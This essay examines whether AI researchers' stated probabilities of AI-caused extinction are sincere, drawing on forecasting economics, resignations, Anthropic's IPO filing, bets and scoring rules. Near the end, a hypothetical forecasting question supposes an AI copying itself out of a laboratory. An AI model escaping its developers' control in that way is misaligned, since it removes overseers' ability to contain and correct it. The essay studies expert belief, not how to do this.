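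An ordinary employee has less reason to lie than her shareholding suggests. Suppose she owns $5 million of shares in a company worth $1.5 trillion, and a frightening post from her would change the company's value by 0.01%. That is $150 million across all the owners, but only $500 for her. An executive who owned 2% of the company would gain or lose $3 million from the same change, so he has more reason to choose his words for their effect. The employee's temptation to reason badly is much larger than her temptation to lie, because concluding that the work is too dangerous to continue may mean giving up an interesting job, any shares she has yet to earn and her good opinion of her last few years.

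It can be hard to tell from a biased forecast whether the forecaster believes it. The economist Takatoshi Ito found in 1990 that exchange-rate forecasts leaned towards whatever would benefit the forecaster's employer. He called these "wishful expectations". According to *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999), he left open whether the forecasters were fooling themselves or deliberately responding to their employers' incentives.

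Forecasts can also lean one way because mistakes in one direction do more harm. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* attributes much of the bias in economic surveys to this. Suppose an official thinks a flood is equally likely to reach any height from 1 to 5 metres, and each metre she underestimates does three times as much harm as each metre she overestimates. She should announce 4 metres, although the middle of her range is 3. A safety researcher who thinks it worse to understate the danger of AI than to overstate it might say 20% for the same reason when her best guess is 10%. She would think she was being cautious, but her answer would mislead anyone who took it as her best guess.

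### Who benefits from which number

The table lists the direction in which each group's interests push. It doesn't show that anyone has given way to the pressure.

| Who | Push on the stated number | Push on the private belief |
|---|---|---|
| Employee with shares | Unclear, since a warning can advertise the product or invite a pause | Down, because a low risk makes the job easier to justify, unless her colleagues admire worry |
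| Executive of an AI company | Unclear for the same reason, and different for customers, regulators and investors | Towards thinking that the risk is lower in his hands than in a rival's |
| Chip maker | Down, since a pause would cut orders | Down |
| Founder who denies the risk | Down, since strict rules would burden his company | Down, and he would also have to admit a public mistake |
| Safety charity | Up, but not so high that donations seem useless | Up, because a large risk makes the work matter |
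| Academic | Up if she wants safety grants, down if her department finds talk of extinction silly | Towards her colleagues' opinion |
| Person who has left a company | Up if she wants an audience, or silence if she has signed an agreement not to criticise | Up, because a large risk justifies leaving |

Jensen Huang of Nvidia mostly fits the chip maker's row. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* quotes him calling the AI companies' fears a "distraction". But he added that if they can't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". That is odd because Nvidia supplies the labs, though he may have meant it as a taunt. Yann LeCun, who founded a $3 billion company and says he isn't worried, fits the row below, although his opinion could have led him to start the company rather than the other way round.

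A charity that wants donations needs the danger to look both large and reducible. Donors may give to malaria research instead if they hear 0.01%, or decide that nothing will help if they hear 99.9%, so an estimate somewhere in between suits the charity best. Its staff have usually taken lower pay to work there, which gives them a personal reason to think the problem is real.

A chart in Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* marks people who lead or co-founded companies building advanced AI as having a conflict of interest. The accompanying note fairly describes this as "not an accusation of dishonesty". But because the chart marks no one else, a reader could easily conclude that the head of a safety charity or an academic with a large safety grant has no interest in the answer, when their interests are just less conspicuous.

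### Forecasters with careers at stake

Economists have studied this problem for decades in professional forecasters of growth and inflation. Many of these forecasters both advise their employers, who want accuracy, and attract clients by getting into the news. The publisher of *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a monthly newsletter of forecasts, honoured the year's most accurate forecaster at a dinner. The *Wall Street Journal* would give a separate article to whoever did best in its survey, but reporters rarely drew attention to the forecasters who did worst.

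Laster and colleagues worked out how such prizes affect what forecasters say. In their model, everyone has the same information, agrees on the probability of each outcome and knows what the others are forecasting. Write f(x) for the probability that the outcome is x, and n(x) for the number of people who forecast x. Those who get it right share a prize of P, so anyone who forecasts x expects to win

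P × f(x) / n(x).

Suppose 20 forecasters compete for $100,000 by predicting next year's growth, and all of them think 3% is the most likely figure, with a probability of 40%. If they all say 3%, they split the prize when they are right, so each can expect 0.4 × $100,000 / 20 = $2,000. If one of them instead says 5%, which she thinks has only a 10% chance, she wins the whole prize when she is right and can expect 0.1 × $100,000 = $10,000. She earns five times as much on average by saying 5%, even though she thinks 3% is more likely.

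Others will copy her, or try 1%, 2% or 4%, until no forecast brings a higher reward than another. The third column of the table shows the resulting forecasts.

| Growth | Probability, on which all agree | Forecasters if only the prize matters | Forecasters if errors also cost them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 2 | 1 |
| 2% | 20% | 4 | 4 |
| 3% | 40% | 8 | 10 |
| 4% | 20% | 4 | 4 |
| 5% | 10% | 2 | 1 |

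When only the prize is at stake, every forecaster can expect $5,000, and the forecasts have the same spread as the probabilities. To an outsider, the experts would seem to disagree widely, although their opinions are identical. In the last column, employers also deduct $1,000 times the square of the error in percentage points. More forecasters then say 3%, but half of all forecasters still give other numbers, and none can expect to earn more by changing their forecast.

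Laster and colleagues compared the model with twenty years of forecasts from *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*. Forecasters at banks and industrial companies, who presumably care most about accuracy, stayed closest to the average forecast. Independent forecasters, who gain most from publicity, strayed furthest from it. The average was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster, so those who wanted only to be right could have copied it. The pattern fits the model well, though independent work may also attract people with unusual opinions.

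Owen Lamont found a similar difference between newer and more experienced forecasters in a 1996 paper on an annual *Business Week* survey. According to Laster and colleagues' summary, people who had been in the industry longer were more willing to depart from the average. This could be because they felt secure enough to say what they thought or because they had learned that clients remember a forecaster who is different, and Lamont's result would look much the same in either case.

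Concern for their reputation can also lead forecasters to stay close to the consensus. If well-informed people usually reach similar conclusions, a client may take an unusual forecast as a sign that the forecaster knows little. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen compared this incentive with that of a winner-take-all contest, in which forecasters want to stand out. *Biased Surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2023) builds on their work.

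Gemmi and Valchev looked for these incentives in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects the views of about 40 economists each quarter. Suppose a forecaster's own model points to 3% growth, last quarter's average forecast was 2%, and the two deserve equal weight. She should say 2.5%, but she might say 2.8% to stand out. Over many quarters, her errors would follow a pattern, because she would keep giving too little weight to what everyone knows. If she wanted to stay with the crowd, she would give that information too much weight.

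Forecasters in the survey gave too little weight to the previous average, as they would if they wanted to stand out. Gemmi and Valchev estimate that the forecasters' real beliefs differed from one another by 20% to 80% less than their answers did. Forecasters who merely overrated their own models might make a similar mistake, but two other results suggest that incentives matter. Forecasters discounted the previous average more than they discounted newly published economic figures, which don't reveal what their rivals think. The Federal Reserve's staff, who forecast for internal use and don't publish for five years, showed no such bias.

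Gemmi and Valchev explain that the forecasters find it convenient to submit the same numbers to the anonymous survey that they give elsewhere under their own names, so anonymity doesn't guarantee honest answers. An AI researcher who has said 20% on several podcasts may likewise write 20% on an anonymous form, even if she first chose that number to impress listeners.

These results don't carry over neatly to P(doom). A contest to forecast economic growth ends when the government publishes the figure, but if AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to award the prize. A forecaster of doom gets attention as soon as she states her number, and any penalty for error will come much later, if ever, so she is freer than an economist to say something extreme. Where reputation matters more than attention, economists can stay close to a single published average, but she will want to stay close to her own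 colleagues' views. Colleagues at a safety institute may think 20% is sensible, while those in a university department may think 0.1% is.

### Comparing insiders with outsiders

If shares affect people's numbers, researchers at AI companies should give different answers from equally knowledgeable researchers elsewhere, so data on respondents' employers would help test this. The AI Impacts median of 10%, from respondents who were mostly academics, is close to the ">10%" that Evan Hubinger gave at Anthropic, but the comparison is weak evidence because Hubinger is one person who chose to post his number and the median doesn't separate academics from company staff.

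Samuel Marks, the Anthropic team leader who backed Coxon's warning, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Nolan notes that he was speaking for himself. Marks has worked with these people, so his impression deserves some weight, but his testimony doesn't show how many colleagues he had in mind or what probabilities they would give.

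Even if he is right that senior staff are more concerned, there could be several reasons. They may know more about the danger. Or they may have joined when the company was small and attracted mainly people who were already worried. If 100 early employees put the risk at 20% and 900 later ones put it at 5%, senior people will be more concerned even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind. Or, like Lamont's experienced forecasters, senior staff may share their juniors' opinions but feel freer to express them.

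Some evidence suggests that owning shares doesn't keep employees quiet. In July 2026, more than 1,300 people at the leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow down automated AI development, though many of them presumably owned shares that could lose value in a slowdown. But we can't tell from their signatures whether they think the risk of catastrophe is 2% or 40%.

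None of these comparisons shows how much pay and shares affect the estimates. It would help to ask the same employees before and after they sold their shares. Anthropic's stock-market listing makes this possible because it will allow staff to sell vested stock, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic closes first day at $97.17 after record $1.5 trillion IPO*. If their estimates changed soon after the sale with no news about the danger, the shares would be a likely reason. But an employee who had persuaded herself of her estimate over several years might take much longer to change it.

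### What leaving cost

People who resign over the danger offer stronger evidence that they believe in it than people who only talk about it, because they may give up money or a career. The strength of that evidence depends on how much they give up.

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, which according to Astral Codex Ten could have cost him $2 million in shares. He then started a non-profit that warns about AI, and he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Like the car seller's guarantee, the refusal was a smaller sacrifice for someone who meant what he said, because a person who believed the 80% figure and planned to save the money would expect only a 20% chance of living to spend it. But someone who put the risk at 5%, or who just hated giving up his right to criticise the company, could also have refused. The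 refusal is therefore good evidence that Kokotajlo wanted to speak freely, but weak evidence that he really puts the risk at 80%.

A former employee who signs such an agreement can't give warnings that disparage the company, so outsiders can't treat her silence as a sign that she left without worries.

Jacob Coxon certainly gave up shares. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that he left after four months, when staff had to stay six before any of their shares vested. If he had only wanted to embarrass Anthropic or become famous, he could have waited two more months and done it as a shareholder. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he attacked both companies in the same post.

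When he resigned, Coxon could hardly have counted on the enormous audience he later gained, since most researchers who leave with a warning are soon forgotten. The shares he lost are therefore still evidence that he was sincere.

At 75 and already famous, Geoffrey Hinton probably lost less money by leaving Google in 2023 than a younger, lesser-known researcher would have. Pride gave him a stronger reason to keep quiet, because he was warning that technology he had helped invent might destroy the world. Believing that his life's work was safe would have been more comfortable, so motivated reasoning, if it affected him, should have lowered his estimate. However, a scientist near the end of his career may enjoy having one more important thing to say.

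Jacob Tsimerman gave up a research career rather than money. In the summer of 2026, immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, the highest honour for a young mathematician, he announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. He has since founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, and Gowers has joined its advisory panel. According to Gowers, Tsimerman moved because he was very worried that AI could kill everyone and because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he liked doing. A mathematician who expects machines to take over his favourite work loses less by abandoning it. Tsimerman's change of career is therefore very good evidence that he expects AI to become powerful, but somewhat weaker evidence of how dangerous he thinks it is.

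All four acts are evidence that the men who left were sincere, but they are weak evidence of what the people who stayed believe. A colleague who stayed may think the danger is imaginary, or may share Coxon's fear and believe she can do more good from inside. The signatories of the July letter were still employees, so counting only resignations would miss many worried people.

### Extinction in a prospectus

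A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must publish a prospectus listing the risks to investors. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission in June 2026. In the public version, which appeared on 26 October, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company acknowledged this concern "within our organization".

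The law gives a company a strong reason to include such a passage whatever it believes. Shareholders who lose money when a risk comes true can sue, and they will find it harder to argue that the company misled them if it had disclosed that risk. Readers who already think Anthropic means its warnings, or that the warnings are publicity, could still take the passage as confirmation.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 0.1% chance that its AI will cause a disaster and that investors will then win $2 billion in a lawsuit because the prospectus didn't mention the danger. The expected cost of leaving out the warning is $2 million. If the chance is 0.001%, the expected cost is still $20,000, which is probably more than it would cost to add a paragraph about the danger. A company that put the risk at 0.001% would therefore have much the same reason to disclose it as one that put it at 10%, so nobody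 can infer a company's estimate from the fact that it included a warning.

The threat of shareholder lawsuits would be an odd reason to disclose a risk of extinction, because no shareholder would be left to sue, but the same passage also covers disasters that people would survive. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* shows that the warning is also conditional on developers building and operating advanced systems without enough safeguards and oversight. Elsewhere, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident, which would matter only if people survived to make claims.

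The trade site State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) pointed out in September that if the company described the danger as its staff did, lawyers and hostile politicians could use the description against it. If it played the danger down, Hubinger's post would contradict it. State of AI expected the company to present extinction in terms of legal and reputational risks. Anthropic wrote at length about lawsuits, regulation and reputation, but it also used the word "existential". Leaving that word out would have been hard to defend after Hubinger had told millions of people what he and his colleagues believed.

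The length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing is a poor measure of how much the company fears catastrophe. Risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, but Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote 69,800 words about risks, compared with 15,600 for Meta and 50,400 for the quantum-computing company Quantinuum. Quantinuum's section is long even though people don't usually see quantum computers as a threat to human survival. Many of Anthropic's pages cover ordinary business risks, such as expensive leases and losing customers.

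The passage is unusual because few companies, if any, had previously suggested that their product could lead to human extinction, according to a Reuters report relayed in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The acknowledgement that people inside Anthropic are concerned is more informative than the warning, because it is a factual statement about the company, which could get into trouble if it were false. It supports what Hubinger and Marks had said about their colleagues, though it doesn't include a number.

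Parts of the prospectus read like an advertisement. Anthropic wrote that building reliable and secure AI is a shared responsibility and that "the market will reward it". The founders' letter to shareholders presents avoiding AI's dangers as one of the company's main purposes. A buyer might conclude that, because AI is dangerous, he should buy shares in the careful company. But Anthropic didn't seem to welcome frightening headlines. After Coxon resigned, it responded with reassurances about its testing and safeguards, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

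Anthropic's spending might be better evidence than its disclosures, if outsiders could see more of it. Hindustan Times reports that the company called safety work "resource-intensive" in its prospectus but didn't say how much it cost. Anthropic has said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety during a sample week in July. That looks small for a company whose chief executive has put the risk as high as 25%, but it may understate the effort, because some safety research needs many skilled people and little computing power.

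### What the share price leaves out

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and investors bid the price up even though they had read that the company's product might end humanity. The company had sold the shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it first planned, and they opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The 17% gain came on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

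Buying Anthropic shares doesn't show that investors disbelieved the warning. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) calls the purchase "both perverse and sensible", because investors can enjoy their profits if the fears are overblown, and it won't matter what they bought if the fears are right.

A little algebra makes the point exact. Suppose an investor has $83, which she will either keep in cash or spend on one share. She thinks the share will be worth V if humanity survives, and she puts the probability of extinction at p. Ignoring interest, she compares

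(1 − p) × V with (1 − p) × $83.

The 1 − p cancels because extinction would make both her share and her cash worthless. She should therefore buy if V is above $83, whether p is 0.1% or 50%. Extinction risk also cancels out of the ratio between two kinds of government bond, so Andrews and Farboodi could use that ratio to look for changes of opinion about something other than extinction.

A fear of extinction could still affect the share price indirectly. An investor who expects frightened governments to pause AI should pay less, because she would be alive to bear the loss. One who thinks AI is powerful enough to be dangerous may pay more. Suppose Ann puts extinction at 1% and expects the share to be worth $90 if humanity survives, while Ben puts it at 20% and expects $150, because he thinks AI will transform the economy if it doesn't kill everyone. By the rule above, Ben will pay up to $150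 and Ann only $90, even though Ben thinks extinction is more likely.

The sellers' behaviour is no easier to interpret. Anthropic's seven founders sold more than 23 million of their own shares in the offering, worth over $1.9 billion at $83 each. People who thought the world might soon end would have a reason to sell shares for money they could spend now, but so would people who had most of their wealth in one company and wanted to buy a house.

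## Whether better questioning can separate belief from signal

Buying or selling a share reveals little about a person's fear of extinction. For ordinary events, such as rain or an election result, researchers can find out what someone believes more directly by paying her according to a proper scoring rule, a formula under which she expects to earn most by reporting her true credence. If they could do the same for P(doom), experts would expect to earn less by exaggerating.

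### Paying for honest answers

A common formula is the quadratic rule. Suppose a forecaster can earn up to £100, and reports a probability q that it will rain tomorrow. She receives

£100 × (1 − (1 − q)²) if it rains

£100 × (1 − q²) if it doesn't.

If her credence in rain is p, her expected payment as a fraction of £100 is

p(1 − (1 − q)²) + (1 − p)(1 − q²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

Her report affects only the last term. A square can't be negative, so she does best to make it zero by reporting q = p.

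A small lie barely reduces her expected payment. If her credence is 10%, she expects £91 for saying 10%, £90.75 for saying 15% and £87 for saying 30%. Suppose her colleagues admire worried people, and each percentage point she adds is worth 20p to her in goodwill. She will then say 20%, which lowers her expected payment by £1 but earns her £2 worth of goodwill. If the top prize were £1,000 instead of £100, she would add only one point.

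People who dislike risk also have a reason to misreport. If the forecaster reports her true belief of 10%, she gets £99 if it stays dry but only £19 if it rains, and she can narrow that gap by reporting a higher number. If she needs four times as much money to be twice as pleased, her best report is about 17%. A researcher can remove this incentive by offering her a chance of winning a fixed prize instead of money, so that £99 becomes a 99% chance. She then either wins the prize or doesn't, so her best report is 10% again. But she has to understand the rule. If she notices only that reporting 0% guarantees the prize if it stays dry, she may report 0%, which lowers her overall chance of winning from 91% to 90%.

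Payment can also expose insincere answers to factual questions. A hypothetical survey asks whether unemployment rose under a Republican president. Without payment, 70% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans say that it did. The researcher offers another random group £1 for a correct answer, and the gap between the parties shrinks from 30 points to 15. Some people in the unpaid group probably gave the answer that favoured their party instead of the one they believed. The remaining 15 points could be sincere disagreement, or £1 may have been too little to make everyone answer sincerely.

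Insincerity may not explain all of the missing 15 points either, because payment also makes people try harder. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) asked 1,284 people to forecast things like Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices a few weeks ahead. They told some people that the five most accurate forecasters would win $100 each, and others that the winners would be picked at random. The people offered prizes for accuracy made better forecasts, but they also spent longer on the survey, with a median of 41 minutes against 37.

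Researchers can pay people for accurate estimates of the unemployment rate because they can check the answers against the published figure. They can't yet check whether AI will cause extinction, and if they wait to find out, they could never pay anyone who correctly predicted it.

### Why the payment fails for extinction

If humanity dies out, the researcher can't pay and the forecaster can't collect. Only the payment for survival is left, so she expects

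(1 − p) × £100 × (1 − q²).

Her expected payment falls as the probability of extinction she reports, q, rises, so she does best by reporting zero, whatever she believes. Someone who is 90% sure of extinction would earn £19 in a surviving world by telling the truth and £100 by saying there was no danger. Even if the researcher offering this payment meant well, it would reward pessimists for hiding their opinions.

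In principle, the researcher can repair the rule by paying in advance. He gives the forecaster what she would have earned if extinction happened, which is £100 × (2q − q²), and if the world survives he collects £200 × q from her. Her expected gain is

£100 × (2q − q² − 2q(1 − p)) = £100 × (p² − (q − p)²),

which is again highest at q = p. Someone who reports 10% receives £19 now and owes £20 later. Someone who reports 90% receives £99 and owes £180.

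The calculation treats a pound later as worth the same as a pound now. If the deadline is ten years away and savings earn 2% a year after inflation, £19 will grow to about £23. A person who sees no risk of extinction could therefore report 10%, repay the £20 and keep the difference.

### Bets that pay the pessimist first

People have made simpler bets on the same principle. *Betting on bad futures*, an online post, describes a bet that the economist Garett Jones suggested in 2012. If Alice thinks the world will end within a year and Bob doesn't, Bob can give her money to enjoy now, and she can repay him with more if the world still exists after that year.

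The economist Bryan Caplan (2017) made such a bet with Yudkowsky. He paid $100, and Yudkowsky promised him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth on that date.

Suppose a pessimist receives X now and repays R if the world survives. If money is equally useful to her on both dates, she is indifferent when X = (1 − p)R, so the repayment that makes the bet fair is

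R = X / (1 − p).

Someone who receives $100 now and makes a repayment only if doom doesn't happen would break even by repaying $111 if they put the chance of doom at 10%, $200 at 50% and $1,000 at 90%. By this calculation, anyone who takes Yudkowsky's side of the bet for the money puts the chance of doom by 2030 at 50% or more.

That conclusion changes if she prefers to have money sooner, or might not repay it. Let D be what a dollar in 2030 is worth to her in today's dollars if she is alive to spend it, and k the chance that she will repay if the world survives. The bet is then fair to her when

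p = 1 − X / (k × D × R).

| Her circumstances | D | k | Credence at which the bet is fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money is equally useful on both dates, and she will repay | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| She discounts later money by 2% a year | 0.77 | 1 | 35% |
| She discounts later money by 5.5% a year | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| She expects to be poorer in 2030, so money will matter more | 1.25 | 1 | 60% |
| She thinks there is a one in four chance that she won't repay | 1 | 0.75 | 33% |

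Her willingness to bet could therefore reflect a strong fear of AI or no fear at all. Caplan described the bet as mainly a wager that real interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year, the rate at which $100 would grow to $200 by 2030 if invested instead.

The economist Scott Sumner asked under Caplan's post how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage after the end of the world. If a pessimist can borrow $100 at 4% a year after inflation, she will owe about $167 in 2030 if the world survives. She should prefer a bank loan to Caplan's bet even if she is certain of doom. The bet makes financial sense only if she can't borrow cheaply.

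Yudkowsky explained in the comments that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his. He asked to bet on the end of the world to "exploit Bryan's amazing bet-winning ability", not to get a cheap loan, and warned readers that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong opinion. Because the bet was a joke for $100, it is poor evidence that he gave the end of the world a 50% chance.

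In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet, with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 2030. Because the bet runs for less than four years, Colbourn is in effect paying real interest of more than 19% a year, so impatience is a less likely explanation than it was for the 2017 bet.

Colbourn had already made a much larger bet in 2024. The other bettor gave €10,000 to a group that campaigns to pause AI, and Colbourn promised to pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or his heirs were alive at the end of 2027. He said the money could do more good before then, and that he wanted to show how serious he was. The bet was therefore openly a signal, and an expensive one for anybody who expects to survive. It shows that he cares a great deal about the danger, but he could have accepted it even if he thought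 the chance of catastrophe by then was well below 50%, as long as he thought the campaign and the publicity were worth several thousand euros.

Bets are even less useful for someone with Hubinger's number. At a credence of 10%, the fair repayment on $100 is $111, which is about 0.8% interest a year over thirteen years. Someone who agreed to pay that much might hold the 10% credence, or might have no fear of AI and want a cheap loan.

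### Scoring answers against other answers

Karger and colleagues score forecasters against one another, so they don't have to wait for the outcome. In reciprocal scoring, a researcher divides people with good forecasting records into separate teams and pays each person for predicting the median forecast of another team. A forecaster who expects the other team to work hard and get close to the truth can best predict its median by looking for the truth herself.

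Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other's answers might agree on one that takes little work. In Karger and colleagues' example, Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize if they give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful modelling, and expect it to lead everyone to the same figure, they will do it too.

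The method worked well in the experiment with Covid cases and oil prices. Karger and colleagues had a third group compete for the same $100 prizes, but told its members that their forecasts would be scored against those of an expert panel. On a scale where lower scores are better, this group's median was −0.52, almost the same as the −0.53 of the group scored against real outcomes. The group with no incentive to be accurate had a median of −0.34. A second measure, which used the whole range of each forecast, slightly favoured scoring against real outcomes.

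Forecasters have much less shared evidence about extinction than about next month's oil price, for which they can all consult today's price. A good record on elections or epidemics also doesn't show that a forecaster is good at estimating the risk of extinction. Even so, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) for using reciprocal scoring on existential risk questions, because events provide so little feedback on those forecasts.

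Reciprocal scoring may produce a good group forecast, but it can hide what an individual believes. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 25%, but expects the other team's median to be 1%, scores best by answering 1%. Karger and colleagues recognise this danger, but answer that it makes little sense to expect bias from forecasters with strong records. The person who believes 25% may still think that such forecasters have a blind spot about AI.

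A whole group can also mislead itself. Suppose that everyone at a safety institute privately puts doom at 8% but believes that the others put it at 20%. In Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster cares partly about the truth and partly about the prize for matching the others. If the prize matters three times as much to her, her best report is

(8% + 3 × 20%) / 4 = 17%.

The institute will then report 17%, although nobody there believes more than 8%. If the researcher publishes that result and asks again, everyone will expect 17% and report about 15%, so repeating the exercise would gradually reveal what they think. Repetition wouldn't work if they cared only about the prize, because they could keep matching one another at 20% forever.

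Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, asks people for their own opinion and for a prediction of how others will answer. Besides rewarding good predictions, it gives each answer a score of

log(share of people who gave the answer / share that people predicted on average),

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer therefore scores well if it turns out to be more common than people expected.

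This can reward honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose a survey asks researchers whether they put P(doom) at 10% or more. Everyone knows that the share who do is either 60% or 20%, and at first considers both equally likely. A researcher who does herself then puts the chance of the higher share at three quarters, while one who doesn't puts it at a third. If everyone else answers honestly, they can expect these scores:

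| The researcher's credence | Expected score for "yes" | Expected score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| Below 10% | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Both do best by telling the truth. But the argument assumes that respondents start with the same idea of how common each opinion might be, and that there are enough of them that one answer makes little difference. AI researchers who move in separate circles may start with very different ideas. Karger and colleagues note that a later variant by Cvitanić and others also assumes a common starting point.

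The truth serum can't distinguish a sincere opinion from a show of loyalty. Suppose all members of the safety community say "yes" out of loyalty and everyone else says "no". If people are as uncertain about the number of members as they were about the number of worried researchers, the same table applies with "member" in place of "10% or more". A member will then expect to earn most by saying "yes", even if her credence is 1%. Karger and colleagues cite work by Frank and others in which Prelec's method made people more honest in online surveys, but that doesn't show it would work in a community where everyone knows the expected answer.

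### Asking with and without an audience

A simpler test for deliberate signalling is to tell a random half of a company's researchers that their answers will appear under their names, and promise the other half anonymity. If the named group's average is 20% and the anonymous group's is 12%, the audience probably accounts for much of the difference. If the named group's average is lower, people are understating their fears in public, as Coxon says they do.

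Employees may not trust a promise of anonymity, so the researcher can ask each of them to toss a coin in private. Anyone who gets heads says "yes", and anyone who gets tails says truthfully whether they put the risk at 10% or more. A "yes" therefore doesn't prove that the person puts the risk that high, but the researcher can still estimate the share of employees who do. Suppose that 65% of the staff say "yes". About 50% would have said it because they got heads, so the other 15% came from the half who got tails. That means about 30% of the staff put the risk at 10% or more.

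Existing anonymous surveys are no substitute, because they ask different people about different events. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes an MIT study in which 272 experts anonymously rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds. The experts gave 18 of these risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. That figure isn't comparable to Hubinger's, though it looks similar, because the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* counts $100 billion of damage as a catastrophe. An expert could therefore give such an answer without expecting anybody to die. The experts also read one another's reasoning between rounds, which may have drawn their answers together despite the anonymity.

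If the named and anonymous groups gave matching answers, that would be evidence that the researchers weren't choosing their numbers to send a message. They could still have picked up the numbers from colleagues or made them up when they received the form.

### Asking the same person again

Repeated questions are better at detecting invented numbers. The AI Impacts surveys gave different wordings to different people, so they couldn't show whether any one researcher contradicted herself. An interviewer can ask one researcher the different wordings a few weeks apart, with other questions in between. If she answers 10%, then 2%, then 30%, without having learned anything new, she has no single settled credence in that range.

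An expert's consistent answers are harder to interpret, because she may only have memorised "10%". So the interviewer should also ask for figures she has never had to give in public. Suppose she puts the chance of superintelligence by 2036 at 60%, the chance that it would then kill everyone at 5%, and the chance of extinction without it at practically zero. Those answers imply a P(doom) of 3%. If she had said 10% earlier, the interviewer can show her the conflict and see which number she gives up.

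An expert's answers may conflict even when she is trying to be honest. Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that such probabilities can be nothing more than guesses, though they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead. Payment and anonymity wouldn't help here, because they can only encourage her to report a credence she already has.

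The interviewer can also ask in advance what would change her mind. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), 21 AI experts and three superforecasters gave interviews that produced 75 forecasting questions meant to be informative about the risk. Suppose one such question is whether an AI will copy itself out of a laboratory by the end of next year. The researcher puts the chance of that at 25%, and says that her P(doom) would rise to 22% if it happened and fall to 6% if it didn't. Her figures fit a present P(doom) of 10%, since

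0.25 × 22% + 0.75 × 6% = 10%.

After the deadline, the interviewer asks again. If no AI has escaped and the expert now says about 6%, she has revised her estimate as she said she would. That would count against the idea that she makes the number up when asked or gives it only as a signal. If she still says 10%, the interviewer needs to ask why, because she may have learned something else in the meantime. One unchanged answer means little, but if she stays at 10% through five such events without a good explanation, she is probably repeating a slogan.

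### Forecasting disasters that leave survivors

Harford suggests that we might learn something about larger disasters from forecasts of smaller ones, which researchers can pay people to make. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the AI models in the project he describes find their own sources and produce new forecasts every week. Their forecasts are below 5% for AI killing about a tenth of humanity by 2050, and 8.5% for a catastrophe on that scale from any cause.

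A large difference between AI forecasters' estimates and those of a laboratory's staff wouldn't establish that the staff are biased, even though the AI forecasters own no shares and have no colleagues to impress. The models could be wrong, since Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Even a correct model can't show whether Hubinger believes his own number.

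To separate belief from signal, a researcher needs forecasts from the people whose sincerity is in doubt. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts about an AI disaster that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Their median probability that it would happen by 2050 was 62%. Their median probability that it would happen by 2031, if it happened at all, was 25%. Someone who held both median views would put the chance of such a disaster by 2031 at about 15%. The institute could score that forecast under the quadratic rule in five years, but could never score the same person's P(doom).

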